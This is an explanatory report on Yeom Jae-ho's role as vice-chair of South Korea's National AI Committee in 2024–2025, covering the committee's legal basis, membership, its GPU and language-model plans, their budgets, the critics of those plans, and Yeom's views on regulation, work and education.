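# Yeom Jae-ho and South Korea's National AI Committee, 2024–2025

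## What was the National AI Committee, and how did Yeom become its vice-chair?

The National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) was South Korea's presidential committee on artificial intelligence policy. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched it in Seoul on 26 September 2024 and chaired it himself. Its vice-chair was Yeom Jae-ho, a scholar of public administration and the president of Taejae University, a private university in Seoul. The committee brought together about thirty experts from outside government and ten ministers. Yoon set it the goal of making South Korea one of the world's three leading AI countries, the "AI top three" or G3. In September 2025 the government of Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee.

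### Yeom before the committee

Yeom's field is government rather than computing. He studied public administration at Korea University in Seoul, earned a doctorate in political science at Stanford and taught public administration at Korea University from 1990, according to Taejae AI Forum's *Jaeho Yeom*, a speaker biography from an event where he gave the welcome address. He later became Korea University's nineteenth president. Since 2023 he has been the first president of Taejae, which the biography describes as Korea's first AI university.

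He had also advised governments before 2024, chairing the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee and sitting on the Presidential Committee on Science and Technology Policy. While vice-chair of the National AI Committee, he also chaired the board of SK Corporation, the holding company of the group that includes the memory-chip maker SK Hynix.

### From a ministry's council to the president's committee

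The committee grew out of a smaller body at the Ministry of Science and ICT, the AI Strategy High-Level Council, which the ministry launched on 4 April 2024 with Yeom and then science minister Lee Jong-ho as co-chairs. The ministry had previously run separate consultative groups on AI chips, law, ethics and training. According to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*, it wanted one body to consider these areas together because generative AI was raising questions well beyond industry. Twenty-three private-sector experts joined, along with senior officials from the science, finance and industry ministries and several other agencies. The journalist Lee (2024), in *Korean big tech firms join Korea's AI strategy council*, put the total at 32 and noted that the members came from beyond the technology sector. The internet companies Naver and Kakao took part,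 as did the chief executive of AmorePacific, the country's largest cosmetics maker.

The government justified all this on economic grounds, presenting AI as a way out of low growth and a low birth rate. In a joint study, the ministry and the consultancy Bain & Company forecast that Korea would gain about 310 trillion won a year by 2026 if it successfully adopted AI across its whole economy. Most of that would be cost savings (185 trillion won), and the rest would be new sales. The estimate depends heavily on AI succeeding in both manufacturing and services.

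The council's members discussed problems and could only suggest policies. The ministries reviewed the suggestions and drew up plans to carry out those they approved. A separate group of more than a hundred AI companies, large and small, submitted requests for investment and support. One of the council's subcommittees, on law and regulation, first met on 16 April to go through the European Union's AI Act, and the science ministry used the occasion to press the National Assembly to pass Korea's pending AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*.

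That same month, at a government meeting on semiconductors, Yoon announced an "AI-Semiconductor Initiative" and a plan for an AI committee under his direct supervision. The Cabinet approved the decree for the committee on 30 July. MLex's *South Korea finalizes plan to set up high-level AI committee* (2024) gives the ministry's launch target as late August to early September, which the government missed by a few weeks. The ministry planned to raise the High-Level Council to presidential level and turn it into the new committee.

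On 31 July, Yoo (2024) reported in *University president named as deputy head of South Korea AI committee* that Yeom had been nominated as the new body's sole deputy head. In April he was co-chair of the earlier body with a minister. From September he was second to the president on a committee where the science minister was one of many members. The presidential office's launch statement lists his appointment but gives no reason for it.

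### What "AI top three" meant

The High-Level Council had already been working towards the goal of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers in April, before the committee existed. At the committee's launch, Yoon promised to reach it by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*. Yoon said experts around the world recognised six AI powers: the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea. On that count, Korea needed to pass at least some of Singapore, France and Britain, which Yoon called "not impossible" with more effort. His office described the leap as "fully possible", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a report of that day's briefing.

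Yoon argued that government and business had together made South Korea a leader in information technology and could do the same in AI. Neither the newspaper's account nor his own office's includes a measure for the ranking. Countries rank differently in AI depending on whether they are compared by research papers, private investment, computing power or the quality of their best models. Without a chosen measure, "top three by 2027" worked more as a rallying phrase than as a target anyone could check. Lee Jae-myung's government later kept the same goal.

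### Members and subcommittees

The decree allowed up to 45 members, and the committee had 43 at its launch. Yoon was the chair, and Yeom was one of thirty private members. The others were ten ministers or officials of ministerial rank, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, who also served as the committee's secretary, and the third deputy director of the National Security Office. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) sets out this membership and describes the committee as the central body for national AI policy.

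The ten government seats went to the ministers for finance, education, science, foreign affairs, the interior, culture and trade, and to the heads of three commissions: communications, personal information protection and the Digital Platform Government, a programme to put public services online. The labour, health, defence, environment and small-business ministers had no seat until the 2025 decree added them. Their absence was odd because the committee's remit included the effects of AI on work.

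The president appointed the private members to two-year terms from technology, economics, the humanities and other fields. One of them, Bae Kyunghoon, became science minister in 2025. BMBWF's *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), a document on the site of Austria's science ministry, lists him as a "Fellow" of the committee for 2024.

Five subcommittees divided the work. The right-hand column below pairs each one with the matters that the decree put before the full committee. This pairing is inferred from the subcommittees' names and is not an official allocation.

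| Subcommittee | Chair | Likely field |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and Innovation | Cho Sung-bae, professor of computer science, Yonsei University | Research and development, investment strategy |
| Industry and Public | Go Jin, former chairman of the Digital Platform Government committee | Use of AI in companies and public services |
| Talent and Infrastructure | Kim Sun, professor of computer engineering, Seoul National University | Training of specialists, data centres |
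| Law and Regulation | Kang Min-goo, head of the law firm Doul | Finding and revising rules that affect AI |
| Safety and Trust | Oh Hye-yeon, professor of computer science, KAIST | Principles of AI ethics, safety |

Three of the five chairs were professors of computing, so the technical expertise was one level below Yeom. Kang was a lawyer. The Asia Business Daily's *Attorney Kang Mingu Appointed Chair of Legal and Institutional Committee* gives his age as 66 and places him in the fourteenth class of the Judicial Research and Training Institute, the state school for Korea's judges and lawyers. The council's group on law and regulation was the direct forerunner of his subcommittee.

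A support group of private experts and civil servants handled the committee's day-to-day work. Judging by the transfer rules in Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025), the group had its own budget, and some of its officials were on loan from other agencies or held a second post at the same time. A global advisory group was also planned. Yoon personally asked Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI projects at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, to join it, and Ng accepted in July 2024.

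The committee's structure did not include a research staff. In *Regulatory Governance for AI Safety*, the legal scholar Kim (2024) expected a separate secretariat to manage the committee's operations and a planned AI Safety Institute to handle the substance of safety policy (legal studies, testing of AI systems, and technical standards).

### What the decree allowed

The committee's legal basis was a presidential decree, the Regulations on the Establishment and Operation of the National AI Committee, which took effect on 6 August 2024. A decree needs the Cabinet's approval but no vote in the National Assembly, so the committee could be set up or abolished quickly. Kim saw this weakness at the time and argued that a statute should establish the committee, as several AI bills then before the Assembly provided.

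The fullest account of the committee's remit under the decree is in The Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. The committee was to deliberate on and coordinate:

- major AI policies;
- strategies for research, development and investment;
- infrastructure such as data centres;
- the identification and improvement of regulations;
- the spread of AI ethics principles;
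- responses to the changes that AI brings to education, labour and the economy.

It could also pass formal resolutions. For example, the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), an agenda paper from February of that year, is a plan to strengthen the country's AI capacity by adding computing infrastructure. The cover sheet lists the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, as the submitter, and the motion is to adopt the plan as attached. So the minister brought a finished text and the committee voted on it. Members may well have shaped the text beforehand in the subcommittees, but in this case at least, the right to submit it was the minister's.

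It is less clear what else the committee could do, because accounts of its power to coordinate differ. The Asia Business Daily described the committee as coordinating AI policy from the start. The law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), which compares the 2024 and 2025 decrees item by item, lists coordination between ministries among the powers added only in 2025, along with setting a national vision with medium- and long-term strategies and checking whether ministries had carried out their AI policies and with what results. The law firm's account is more reliable on this point because it compares the two legal texts, while the newspaper was relaying a ministry announcement. In the 2024 announcement, "coordinate" probably meant bringing people together rather than having the authority to settle a dispute between two ministers.

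Shin & Kim describe the old committee as a body that concentrated on giving advice, which slightly understates its role given the February resolution. In July 2025, the government proposed to strengthen the committee. MLex's *South Korea moves to reinforce AI policy control with decree amendment* (2025) presents the power to deliberate and decide on key matters as something the amendment would add. The committee could already make decisions, but it had no way to track what the ministries did with them.

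### What stayed with the ministries

Drafting, spending and execution stayed with the ministries. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Committee to Draw the 'Big Picture' for AI Policy* describes their work in July 2025, when the 2024 decree was still in force. The science ministry was leading a 1.46 trillion won purchase of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run). The trade ministry was responsible for smart factories and autonomous robots. The small-business ministry was supporting AI start-ups, and the education ministry was developing AI teaching material.

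The newspaper describes the results as fragmented, with the science, finance and trade ministries each pursuing its own policy. The National Science and Technology Advisory Council had tried to coordinate them, but its opinions were not binding. An industry official told the paper that each new AI policy used to come with an ad hoc committee, which then disappeared. Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024 and the impeachment that followed were partly to blame, because they had paralysed the National AI Committee for months. But even without that disruption, the decree would have given the committee no power to check on the trade ministry's work on robots.

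### The vice-chair's formal role

In 2024 the committee had only one vice-chair, whom the president picked from among the private members. Like the other private members, Yeom had a two-year term, though the 2025 decree ended the terms of all serving members early. Neither The Asia Business Daily's summary of the 2024 decree nor Shin & Kim's comparison lists any separate duty or power for the vice-chair. Yeom's recorded part in the launch was receiving his letter of appointment from Yoon and giving a presentation on the committee's vision and mission.

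The post was also part-time. Yeom was running a university throughout, and Shin & Kim list making the private vice-chair's job full-time among the reforms of 2025. The committee's secretary, meanwhile, was the president's science aide. When the new government began redesigning the committee, an industry official urged it to appoint someone influential as a standing vice-chair, so that the committee would not become "a mere formality".

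## What did the committee's plenary meetings adopt?

The National AI Committee's first plenary meeting, in September 2024, set goals for computing power, investment, skills and safety. The third, in February 2025, adopted detailed plans, and almost all the new money that followed went to computing. Judging by the committee's numbering, a second plenary took place between them, but there is no known public record of it.

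### September 2024: a policy direction

On 26 September 2024 Science Minister Yoo Sang-im presented the "policy direction" for a national AI strategy (국가 AI 전략 정책 방향). In November the ministry was still planning to establish the strategy itself, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Establishing National AI Strategy"*.

Computing had the most precise target. The government would raise the country's stock of recent GPUs to more than 2 exaflops (2 billion billion calculations a second), fifteen times the existing level. The presidential office said this was equivalent to 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, The Asia Business Daily reported from the day's briefing. Dividing by fifteen gives a starting stock of about 2,000, close to the 1,961 H100s an industry survey counted nationwide in 2023. A National AI Computing Center costing up to 2 trillion won was to supply much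 of the increase. A joint public-private company would build it by 2030 with private investment and loans from the state-run Korea Development Bank.

The largest sum of the day was the 65 trillion won that private companies had told the government they were willing to invest in AI between 2024 and 2027. The government offered tax breaks in return. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI* converts the sum to $48.9 billion, or about $12 billion a year. That annual amount is nearly nine times the $1.4 billion that a paper before the committee gave five months later, citing Stanford University, for private AI investment in Korea. The two figures probably cover different things, since a large company's own chips and data centres could count towards the pledge without being counted as investment in AI firms. Neither newspaper breaks the 65 trillion won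 down by company or purpose.

To promote AI adoption, the ministry promised measures for eight industries, including manufacturing, finance and medicine, as well as AI services in eighteen parts of the public sector and AI textbooks in schools, but it set no target adoption rates. It also wanted ten AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) and 200,000 skilled people by 2030. These targets appear in the Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"*, along with a goal of 310 trillion won in economic gains by 2026, a figure that had been a forecast in April.

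On safety, the government promised to open an AI Safety Institute in November and to enact the AI Basic Act by the end of the year. The National Assembly passed the act in December.

### The second meeting

The agenda papers of 20 February 2025 are marked "third meeting", so the committee must have counted a second one after the launch. Its date, form and agenda are unknown. Two other meetings from those months are easy to mistake for it. On 27 November, the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, chaired a meeting on industrial competitiveness that discussed AI, but the Asia Business Daily's *Aiming to Become a Top 3 AI Powerhouse* describes it as a meeting of ministers. Ministers also met on 22 January 2025 to approve the plan for the computing centre.

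It is also unclear whether the committee held a fourth plenary before the new government replaced it. A paper the ministries issued in April 2025 refers to the February meeting and mentions no later one.

### February 2025: the computing plan

Choi chaired the third plenary as acting president because the Assembly had impeached Yoon. The agenda had three items: computing and national AI capability, AI start-ups, and data. Yeom's name does not appear in the papers on the first two items. The small-business minister, who had no seat on the committee, submitted the start-ups paper.

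Choi had already announced the main numbers on 17 February at the third meeting of the AI Computing Infrastructure Special Committee, a smaller body under the National AI Committee that Choi chaired. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Expand AI Computing with 18,000 GPUs* reports that its members included the heads of two state-run banks, the financial regulator and professors, and that it dealt with practical matters such as sites, electricity and loans for the computing centre. The special committee discussed the chips, and the plenary adopted the wider plan at its own third meeting three days later.

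In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had changed the argument over chips by releasing a strong model that it said it had built cheaply. In the National AI Committee's computing paper, the ministries wrote that DeepSeek had used 2,000 H800s, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The ministries saw this as a reason to get more chips rather than to focus on better algorithms, because a single Chinese firm had used about as many chips as Korea had H100s in 2023. Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each.

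They also compared two training runs. A foreign company, "M", trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 16,000 H100s in 54 days. A Korean company, "L", needed 120 days to train a model with 32 billion parameters because it had only 512 chips. The Korean company could therefore make fewer training attempts in a year, even though its model was much smaller.

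The plan had three stages:

- **At once:** the government would make more use of chips already in Korea, including 416 H100s it had secured at a data centre in Gwangju, and rent others from cloud companies.
- **By mid-2026:** it would add 18,000 advanced GPUs. Of these, 10,000 were to come within 2025 and go into spare space in private data centres, so that the National AI Computing Center could start serving users before it had a building. The other 8,000 would go into a new national supercomputer for researchers, costing 448.3 billion won.
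- **By 2030:** the centre would be in full operation, with Korean-made AI chips making up half of its capacity.

An extra 18,000 GPUs is about nine times the baseline of 1,961 H100s, but that baseline was old and excluded every other type of chip. By April 2025, one Korean AI executive put the national total, public and private, at about 3,500 high-performance GPUs.

The ministries also tried to make it cheaper for companies to build their own data centres. Companies would get tax credits of 30 to 50 per cent on AI research and 15 to 35 per cent on investment. Korean law requires lifts and works of art in large buildings, and under the plan local governments would ask data centres for only the minimum of each.

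### Why 10,000 chips?

A footnote to the plan gives an example in which the government supports ten companies, each needing about 2,000 H100s to develop its own model. Supporting them all at once would take 20,000 chips. In the example, five companies use the chips in the first half of the year and the other five in the second, so only 10,000 H100s are needed, at an estimated cost of about 0.8 trillion won, or 80 million won a chip.

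This was an illustration, not a budget, and the result depends heavily on how long each company needs the chips. If each company needed its 2,000 chips for a full year, the same purchase would serve five companies instead of ten.

The idea closely follows a request from industry. In an expert comment attached to the plan, the head of a company identified only as "U" predicted that giving 10,000 GPUs to ten firms would produce ten companies like DeepSeek by the end of the year. Elsewhere, the paper describes "U" as the maker of the Solar Pro model, which suggests it is the start-up Upstage. Upstage's chief executive had also presented policy recommendations to the special committee on 17 February.

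### World Best LLM and general intelligence

The chips were meant mainly for the World Best LLM project. The government would choose a small number of Korean teams through an open competition and give them GPUs and data to build a world-class large language model. Each team would set its own target, such as a Korean reasoning model or the cheapest small model in the world. Government offices would then be early customers for the best models. Choi presented the project at the plenary as a way to speed up development of a world-class Korean model, and Jie (2025) reported it under the headline *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'*.

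A separate programme was to go beyond language models. The science ministry had requested 931.3 billion won, or about 133 billion won a year from 2026 to 2032, for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI with the abilities of a skilled adult. The state was to provide all but 43.8 billion won of the total. In February the funding had not yet been approved, as the project had entered the preliminary feasibility review required for large public programmes only in January.

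The ministries were to report their progress to the committee every six months, while the subcommittees worked out the details. This partly made up for the committee's lack of power to check on the ministries, but only the ministries' own plan required them to report. Counting from February, the first reports would have been due around August 2025, just before the committee was replaced.

### Start-ups and the use of AI

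The National AI Committee's start-up paper, *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025), included the adoption target that had been missing in September. According to the paper, about 28 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI, and the small-business ministry wanted 50 per cent by 2027. The ministry also aimed for five AI unicorns by then, up from none, and for 100 specialist firms in manufacturing AI, up from 14 by its own count.

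The ministry judged that buyers and sellers of AI could not find each other. Start-ups developed technology without a clear customer, large companies built their own tools because they feared leaks, and small manufacturers did not know which product they needed. The ministry's plan included joint projects between start-ups and large companies, and an increase in "autonomous manufacturing" projects from 26 in 2024 to 200 by 2027. Funds of about 3 trillion won were to invest in the start-ups, although some of the money was also open to other high-technology firms.

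### April 2025: the budget

On 15 April the ministries set out how they would pay for the February plan, in a joint follow-up paper, *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* (2025). The government was asking the Assembly for a supplementary budget of about 1.84 trillion won for AI programmes that had only 181 billion won in the original 2025 budget.

The 10,000 GPUs now cost 1.46 trillion won, about 80 per cent more than the 0.8 trillion in February's example. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the new one included servers and software to run the chips together. The earlier estimate also assumed H100s, whereas the ministries had not yet chosen a chip model. The OECD's AI policy database records a purchase of 13,000 GPUs for about the same sum, announced in July.

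The World Best LLM project received 193.6 billion won: 157.6 billion to rent GPUs, 30 billion for data, 5 billion to attract researchers from abroad and 1 billion for running costs. The ministries were considering supporting up to five teams for up to three years, with teams competing each year to keep their support. For 2025 they planned to rent at least 1,000 H100s and 1,000 of the newer B200s. Split among five teams, that would be 400 chips each, a fifth of what one company needed in the February example. The B200's higher speed narrows the gap somewhat. Teams would move to the government's own GPUs in 2026.

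The February target was for Korean-made chips to reach 50 per cent of the computing centre by 2030, but the schedule for April weakened this to "up to" 50 per cent.

### Where safety stood

One of the four flagship projects in September covered AI safety, security and global leadership. The government put the new AI Safety Institute inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics, with an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Officials tended to explain safety using the examples of deepfakes and fake news, which they expected the committee's Safety and Trust subcommittee to deal with.

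In the February computing paper the institute appears once, under "disaster and safety", next to smart surveillance cameras. It was to lead cooperation with other countries, including a system by which Korea, the United States and Britain would recognise each other's AI safety tests. The budget for this in 2025 was 3.6 billion won. Comparing that with the AGI request would be misleading, since the latter covers seven years and had no approval. The fair comparison is with the other sector projects for 2025 in the same paper:

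| Project | 2025 budget (billion won) |
|---|---|
| AI in public services | 25.4 |
| Medical AI | 16.2 |
| Media and culture | 8.1 |
| Legal services | 6.8 |
| Safety systems for factories | 6.6 |
| Surveillance cameras (data and Korean chips) | 4.7 |
| AI model for the courts | 4.7 |
| International AI safety cooperation | 3.6 |
| Academic research tools | 2.8 |

Safety cooperation was the second-smallest item, at under 5 per cent of the total. That item does not cover all of the institute's spending, but it shows how little of the plan concerned the risks of the models it funded. The April follow-up does not mention the institute, and its extra 1.84 trillion won includes no line for AI safety. Under "disaster and safety", it lists camera data, tools that generate disaster scenes for training, and tests of Korean chips.

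### Objections at the April roundtable

On 29 April, two weeks after the follow-up, the Korean Academy of Science and Technology held a public roundtable on the "top three" goal. Lee Kyung-woo, head of the committee's support group, presented the government's policy. Cho Sung-bae, who chaired the committee's technology subcommittee, also chaired the roundtable. The academy printed the panellists' statements in *AI 3대 강국을 향한 우리의 전략* (2025). Two of the critics worked for the committee, one as an expert adviser and one as a subcommittee member.

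Bang Eun-joo, an editor at the technology news site ZDNet Korea, thought the sums were far too small. Bang argued that AI deserved as much as the Seoul–Busan expressway, which cost more than 50 trillion won in today's money to build around 1970. The 1.8 trillion won in the supplementary budget was tiny compared with Stargate, the American data-centre project, which the ministries' own February paper puts at 730 trillion won over four years. The ministries aimed to use public money to attract private investment, through tax credits and up to 2.5 trillion won in state-backed loans. Stargate is itself a private venture, so the better comparison is with the 65 trillion won that Korean companies had talked of investing, also over four years, which is still less than a tenth of Stargate's total.

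Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru and the committee's expert adviser, doubted the direction of the spending. Almost every recent policy concentrated on foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, and Kim asked whether Korea could realistically build a competitive one. Kim argued that even 18,000 or 40,000 H100 chips would not be enough, because one foreign company had 350,000. Kim also disputed the government's assessment of Korea's standing. The February paper cited Boston Consulting Group, among others, in placing Korea level with Singapore, Britain and France, but the firm's latest report had put Korea in the second tier, with Malaysia and Taiwan.

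The plan responds to such doubts mostly by quoting experts, who argued that foreign models would serve other countries' interests, languages and cultures, and that Korea could lose defence and other strategic markets without a model of its own. These are reasons to want a Korean model, but they are not evidence that 10,000 chips would produce a good one.

Others objected that the government was neglecting the use of AI. Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST, gave a talk titled "The country that uses AI well is the true AI power". Joo Young-sup of Seoul National University proposed that Korea follow quickly in basic AI technology, aiming for third place, but try to lead the world in industrial uses, where it already had strong carmakers, chipmakers and battery firms and the data they produce. The government's start-up plan and sector projects pursue much the same aim, but the April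 budget supports the critics. Of the 1.84 trillion won in new money, 60 billion, or about 3 per cent, went to the section on AI transformation, most of it for an investment fund.

Lee Je-hyun, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Energy Research and a member of the committee's industry subcommittee, worried that large clusters might absorb the money for smaller machines. Most applied research still relied on older machine learning and numerical simulation, which may need only a few GPUs, or ordinary processors with plenty of memory. The plan partly addressed this concern. It reserved the new supercomputer mainly for researchers and funded 600 more rented H100s outside the World Best LLM project, but it had nothing for laboratories that wanted small equipment of their own. Lee did not oppose the language-model project, and wanted it to aim for strong reasoning rather than another chatbot.

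Lee also questioned the assumption that Korea lacked talent. Lee argued that many people in companies and public bodies could already apply AI but hid the skill because they had seen colleagues who showed it overwhelmed by extra work for little reward. The plan's money for talent went instead to graduate schools, postdoctoral researchers and grants of up to 2 billion won a year for each top researcher recruited from abroad.

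## How did Yeom explain the committee's mandate and the risks of AI?

At the first plenary meeting, on 26 September 2024, Yeom gave a presentation on the "Vision and Mission" of the National AI Committee to President Yoon, ministers and private members. Neither of two accounts of the meeting records how Yeom explained the mandate. The presidential office summarised Yoon's opening remarks at length but gave only the title of Yeom's talk, and the Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* quotes only Yoon.

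Yeom's views on AI are easier to trace in interviews and speeches from before and after his term. In them, he repeatedly argued that Korea's schools, workplaces and politics still follow habits from the age of mass production, and that digital technology has made those habits obsolete.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Yeom's role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2023 | Interview at his SK office | Readers of a business newspaper | Chair, Digital New Order Council |
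| 8 May 2024 | Korea Herald Global Business Forum, Seoul | Mostly chief executives and business people | Co-chair, AI Strategy High-Level Council |
| 22 May 2024 | AI Global Forum, Seoul | Experts and officials, in a session on digital rights | Co-chair, AI Strategy High-Level Council |
| 26 September 2024 | First plenary meeting | The National AI Committee | Vice-chair |
| 22 October 2025 | Lecture at Pukyong National University | About 150 university staff | Former vice-chair |
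| March 2026 | Interview at Taejae University | Newspaper readers | Former vice-chair |
| July 2026 | Interview about Taejae's new graduate school | Newspaper readers | Former vice-chair |
| 18 November 2026 | Times Higher Education summit, Seoul | A higher-education conference | Former vice-chair |

### What the committee was for

President Yoon told the launch meeting that the committee would "take the lead and serve as a driving force" in the country's AI transformation. The presidential office expected it to bring government and business together. These descriptions come from Yoon and his office, though Yeom may have said similar things.

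Yeom's closest comparable remarks describe an earlier body, the Digital New Order Council, a group of about twenty experts that the science ministry had set up. In the March 2023 interview, The Asia Business Daily's *Creating a Digital Rights Charter, an Expression of Korea's Confidence*, he said the council's job was to work out the problems of the digital revolution in advance and set standards for dealing with them. He wanted Korea to go first and other countries to follow. He argued that Korean dramas and music had given the country confidence, so it could also tell the world, "Come on, let's try it here."

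Yeom's ambition to write rules that others would adopt differed from Yoon's goal of reaching the AI top three, largely through computing power and investment. Yeom's two longest interviews, from 2023 and March 2026, mention neither GPUs nor the top-three goal. In the second, Financial News' *Beyond Using AI to Becoming 'AI Natives'... Start by Changing University Education* (2026), the reporter credits Yeom's experience as the committee's first vice-chair, but Yeom does not mention the committee in any of his answers. The profile at the end still lists him as vice-chair, six months after the government replaced the committee.

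The presidential office's wording refers to the vision and mission of the committee itself, so Yeom was not necessarily claiming a power he lacked in the launch talk. If "vision" meant a vision for the country, the talk's title went beyond the committee's powers, because the government did not give the committee power over a national vision until 2025, as Shin & Kim note. Yoon's phrase "driving force" is harder to reconcile with the decree, which gave the committee no way to check on the ministries. The AI Basic Act of December 2024 at least gave the committee a basis in statute. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the committee and the AI Safety Institute together as parts of the system the act would establish.

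In 2023 Yeom said SK's board should point out what the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had missed and voice opposing opinions. That board evaluated the chief executive and controlled executives' pay. The National AI Committee had no such power over ministers. The president chaired it and had appointed all its private members. It is unknown whether Yeom tried to take the same approach to dissent on the committee.

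### The state and the private sector

In March 2026, Yeom said governments might come to play only a minimal role while companies take on far more responsibility for "setting social agendas". He was answering a question about what universities should train people for, and did not explain which tasks governments would give up.

The committee's plans, by contrast, had the state buying chips, choosing teams to build language models and supplying those teams with data. Yeom's remark was a forecast about the long run, so it does not amount to a rejection of those plans, but it suggests that they may not reflect his own view of what the state should do.

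He had been more positive about government in 2023, at least in some areas. He wanted it to lead on digital standards and set up a data office, because he thought gathering data in one place mattered even more than producing statistics. But he wanted it to do less about working hours, and called it ridiculous for the state to punish employers for how long their staff worked.

Yeom also had private-sector experience, having chaired SK's board since 2019. At the committee's launch, Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the group's chipmaker, SK Hynix, presented the private sector's investment plans and its requests to government. Neither account of the launch mentions the connection. It does not show that SK influenced the committee's decisions, but it is relevant to Yeom's later prediction that companies would play a larger public role.

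### Regulation and safety

Yeom made his fullest case for regulation before he joined the committee. In 2023 he said that mass production had made people prosperous but had also left pollution and waste, which were hard to clean up because nobody had paid attention to them early enough. He did not want to repeat the mistake with digital technology. The harms he named were phone fraud, pornography, hacking, false information and the use of ChatGPT to plagiarize ideas.

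He proposed starting with a broad charter of digital rights and then tackling the issues one by one. The government announced such a charter in September 2023 and followed it with twenty policy tasks on 21 May 2024. The next day, at a session on digital rights, Yeom compared AI to Gutenberg's printing press and said he expected major changes in education, law, healthcare and social systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* quotes him as saying it was time to consider how to solve the resulting problems, but not as proposing a solution.

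In 2023, Yeom used the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of how an authority comes to set standards that the rest of the world accepts. Anyone can create a new drug, he said, but it has to pass the agency's checks before people recognise it. He wanted the council to study how new authorities of that kind would emerge. He did not propose that developers need a licence before releasing an AI model, although the comparison could be read that way.

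At the launch, Yoon said he wanted to reform copyright and privacy rules so that they protected core values without holding back innovation. The AI Basic Act combined support for industry with rules meant to build trust in generative AI and in "high-impact" uses. Yeom's quoted remarks do not show what he thought of Yoon's proposal or the Act.

Yeom attended the opening of the AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024. The institute's remit covered risks from AI's technical limits, from misuse and from loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* lists Yeom as a guest and takes its quotations from the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo. Kim promised to assess and reduce the risks of AI and to help Korean companies with risks that could hurt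 their competitiveness abroad. Yeom's attendance is some evidence of the committee's link to the institute but little evidence of his own views.

In the statements found, Yeom does not address loss of control of AI or its large-scale misuse, such as to build weapons or attack infrastructure. This does not show what he thinks of those risks, since most of his interviews were about universities and business, and a reporter would have had to raise the subject.

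The Financial News reporter raised a different risk, that AI would weaken students' critical thinking and memory, and Yeom rejected it. He said that as a student in the 1970s he could remember about a hundred phone numbers and now could not remember two, but he did not believe smartphones had made him less intelligent. He thought AI would free people from useless skills and push them towards higher ones. His example is a better response to the worry about memory than to the worry about critical thinking. A student who lets AI write an argument may skip the practice the assignment was meant to provide, while someone who stores phone numbers in a device gives up only a small chore.

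### Work

Yeom said in 2023 that work would probably change more than anything else in the digital age. At the time he mostly meant when and where people worked. Politicians were arguing over whether the maximum working week should be 52 or 60 hours, and he thought both sides were stuck in the factory age. He cited Woowa Brothers, a Korean company whose employees could work online from Europe for a month. He was also hostile to guaranteed employment and compared the demand for job security to feudalism.

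In May 2024 Yeom told the Korea Herald forum that the world had entered an era of volatility and uncertainty while people still thought in twentieth-century terms. He said that by 2030, 85 per cent of jobs would be ones that had not existed in the twentieth century. Choi Jeong-yoon's news report, *University president proposes strategies for AI era*, gives no source for this figure. The figure would also include every occupation that the internet and smartphones had created since 2000, so it is not a forecast of the effect of AI alone. Yeom advised the business audience to challenge themselves, enjoy their work and "be a voice, not an echo".

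In 2026 he went further and questioned whether most people would have employers. He told Financial News that living on a company salary was only about a century old, and that people were wrong to treat the lack of a job as a disaster. He said AI and robots would take over the tasks that had turned people into "machine parts", and more people would start their own ventures. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might remove the fear of hunger and homelessness. In July he told the *Electronic Times* (2026), a Korean technology newspaper, that robots would take over production and AI would take over the office work that had grown up during the twentieth century to manage it.

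The basic income Yeom described would require a government to raise and pay out very large sums, yet in the same interview he expected governments to shrink to a minimal role. He did not say who would fund it, or how people would live between losing their salaries and receiving it.

### Education

Yeom has spoken most about education, and his position has barely changed. In 2023 he said that Taejae's professors "do not teach". After twelve weeks of training, they lead discussions in classes of fewer than twenty, and students practise skills such as critical thinking and communication before they specialise. In October 2025, a few weeks after the committee had ended, he told the staff of Pukyong National University that universities should develop students' ability to solve problems in uncertain conditions instead of simply passing on knowledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What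 Are University Innovation Strategies in the AI Era?* In November 2026 he said that he tells his professors, "Don't teach anything at all."

AI became more central to his approach. Because Taejae teaches online, it can record who speaks in class, for how long and what they say. Software analyses the recordings, and students get individual feedback. Jhoo (2026) reported from the November summit, in *University leaders call for practical AI training, commercialization*, that the software also tracks professors. Yeom complains that ordinary lectures disappear as soon as they end and leave no data on how students learn.

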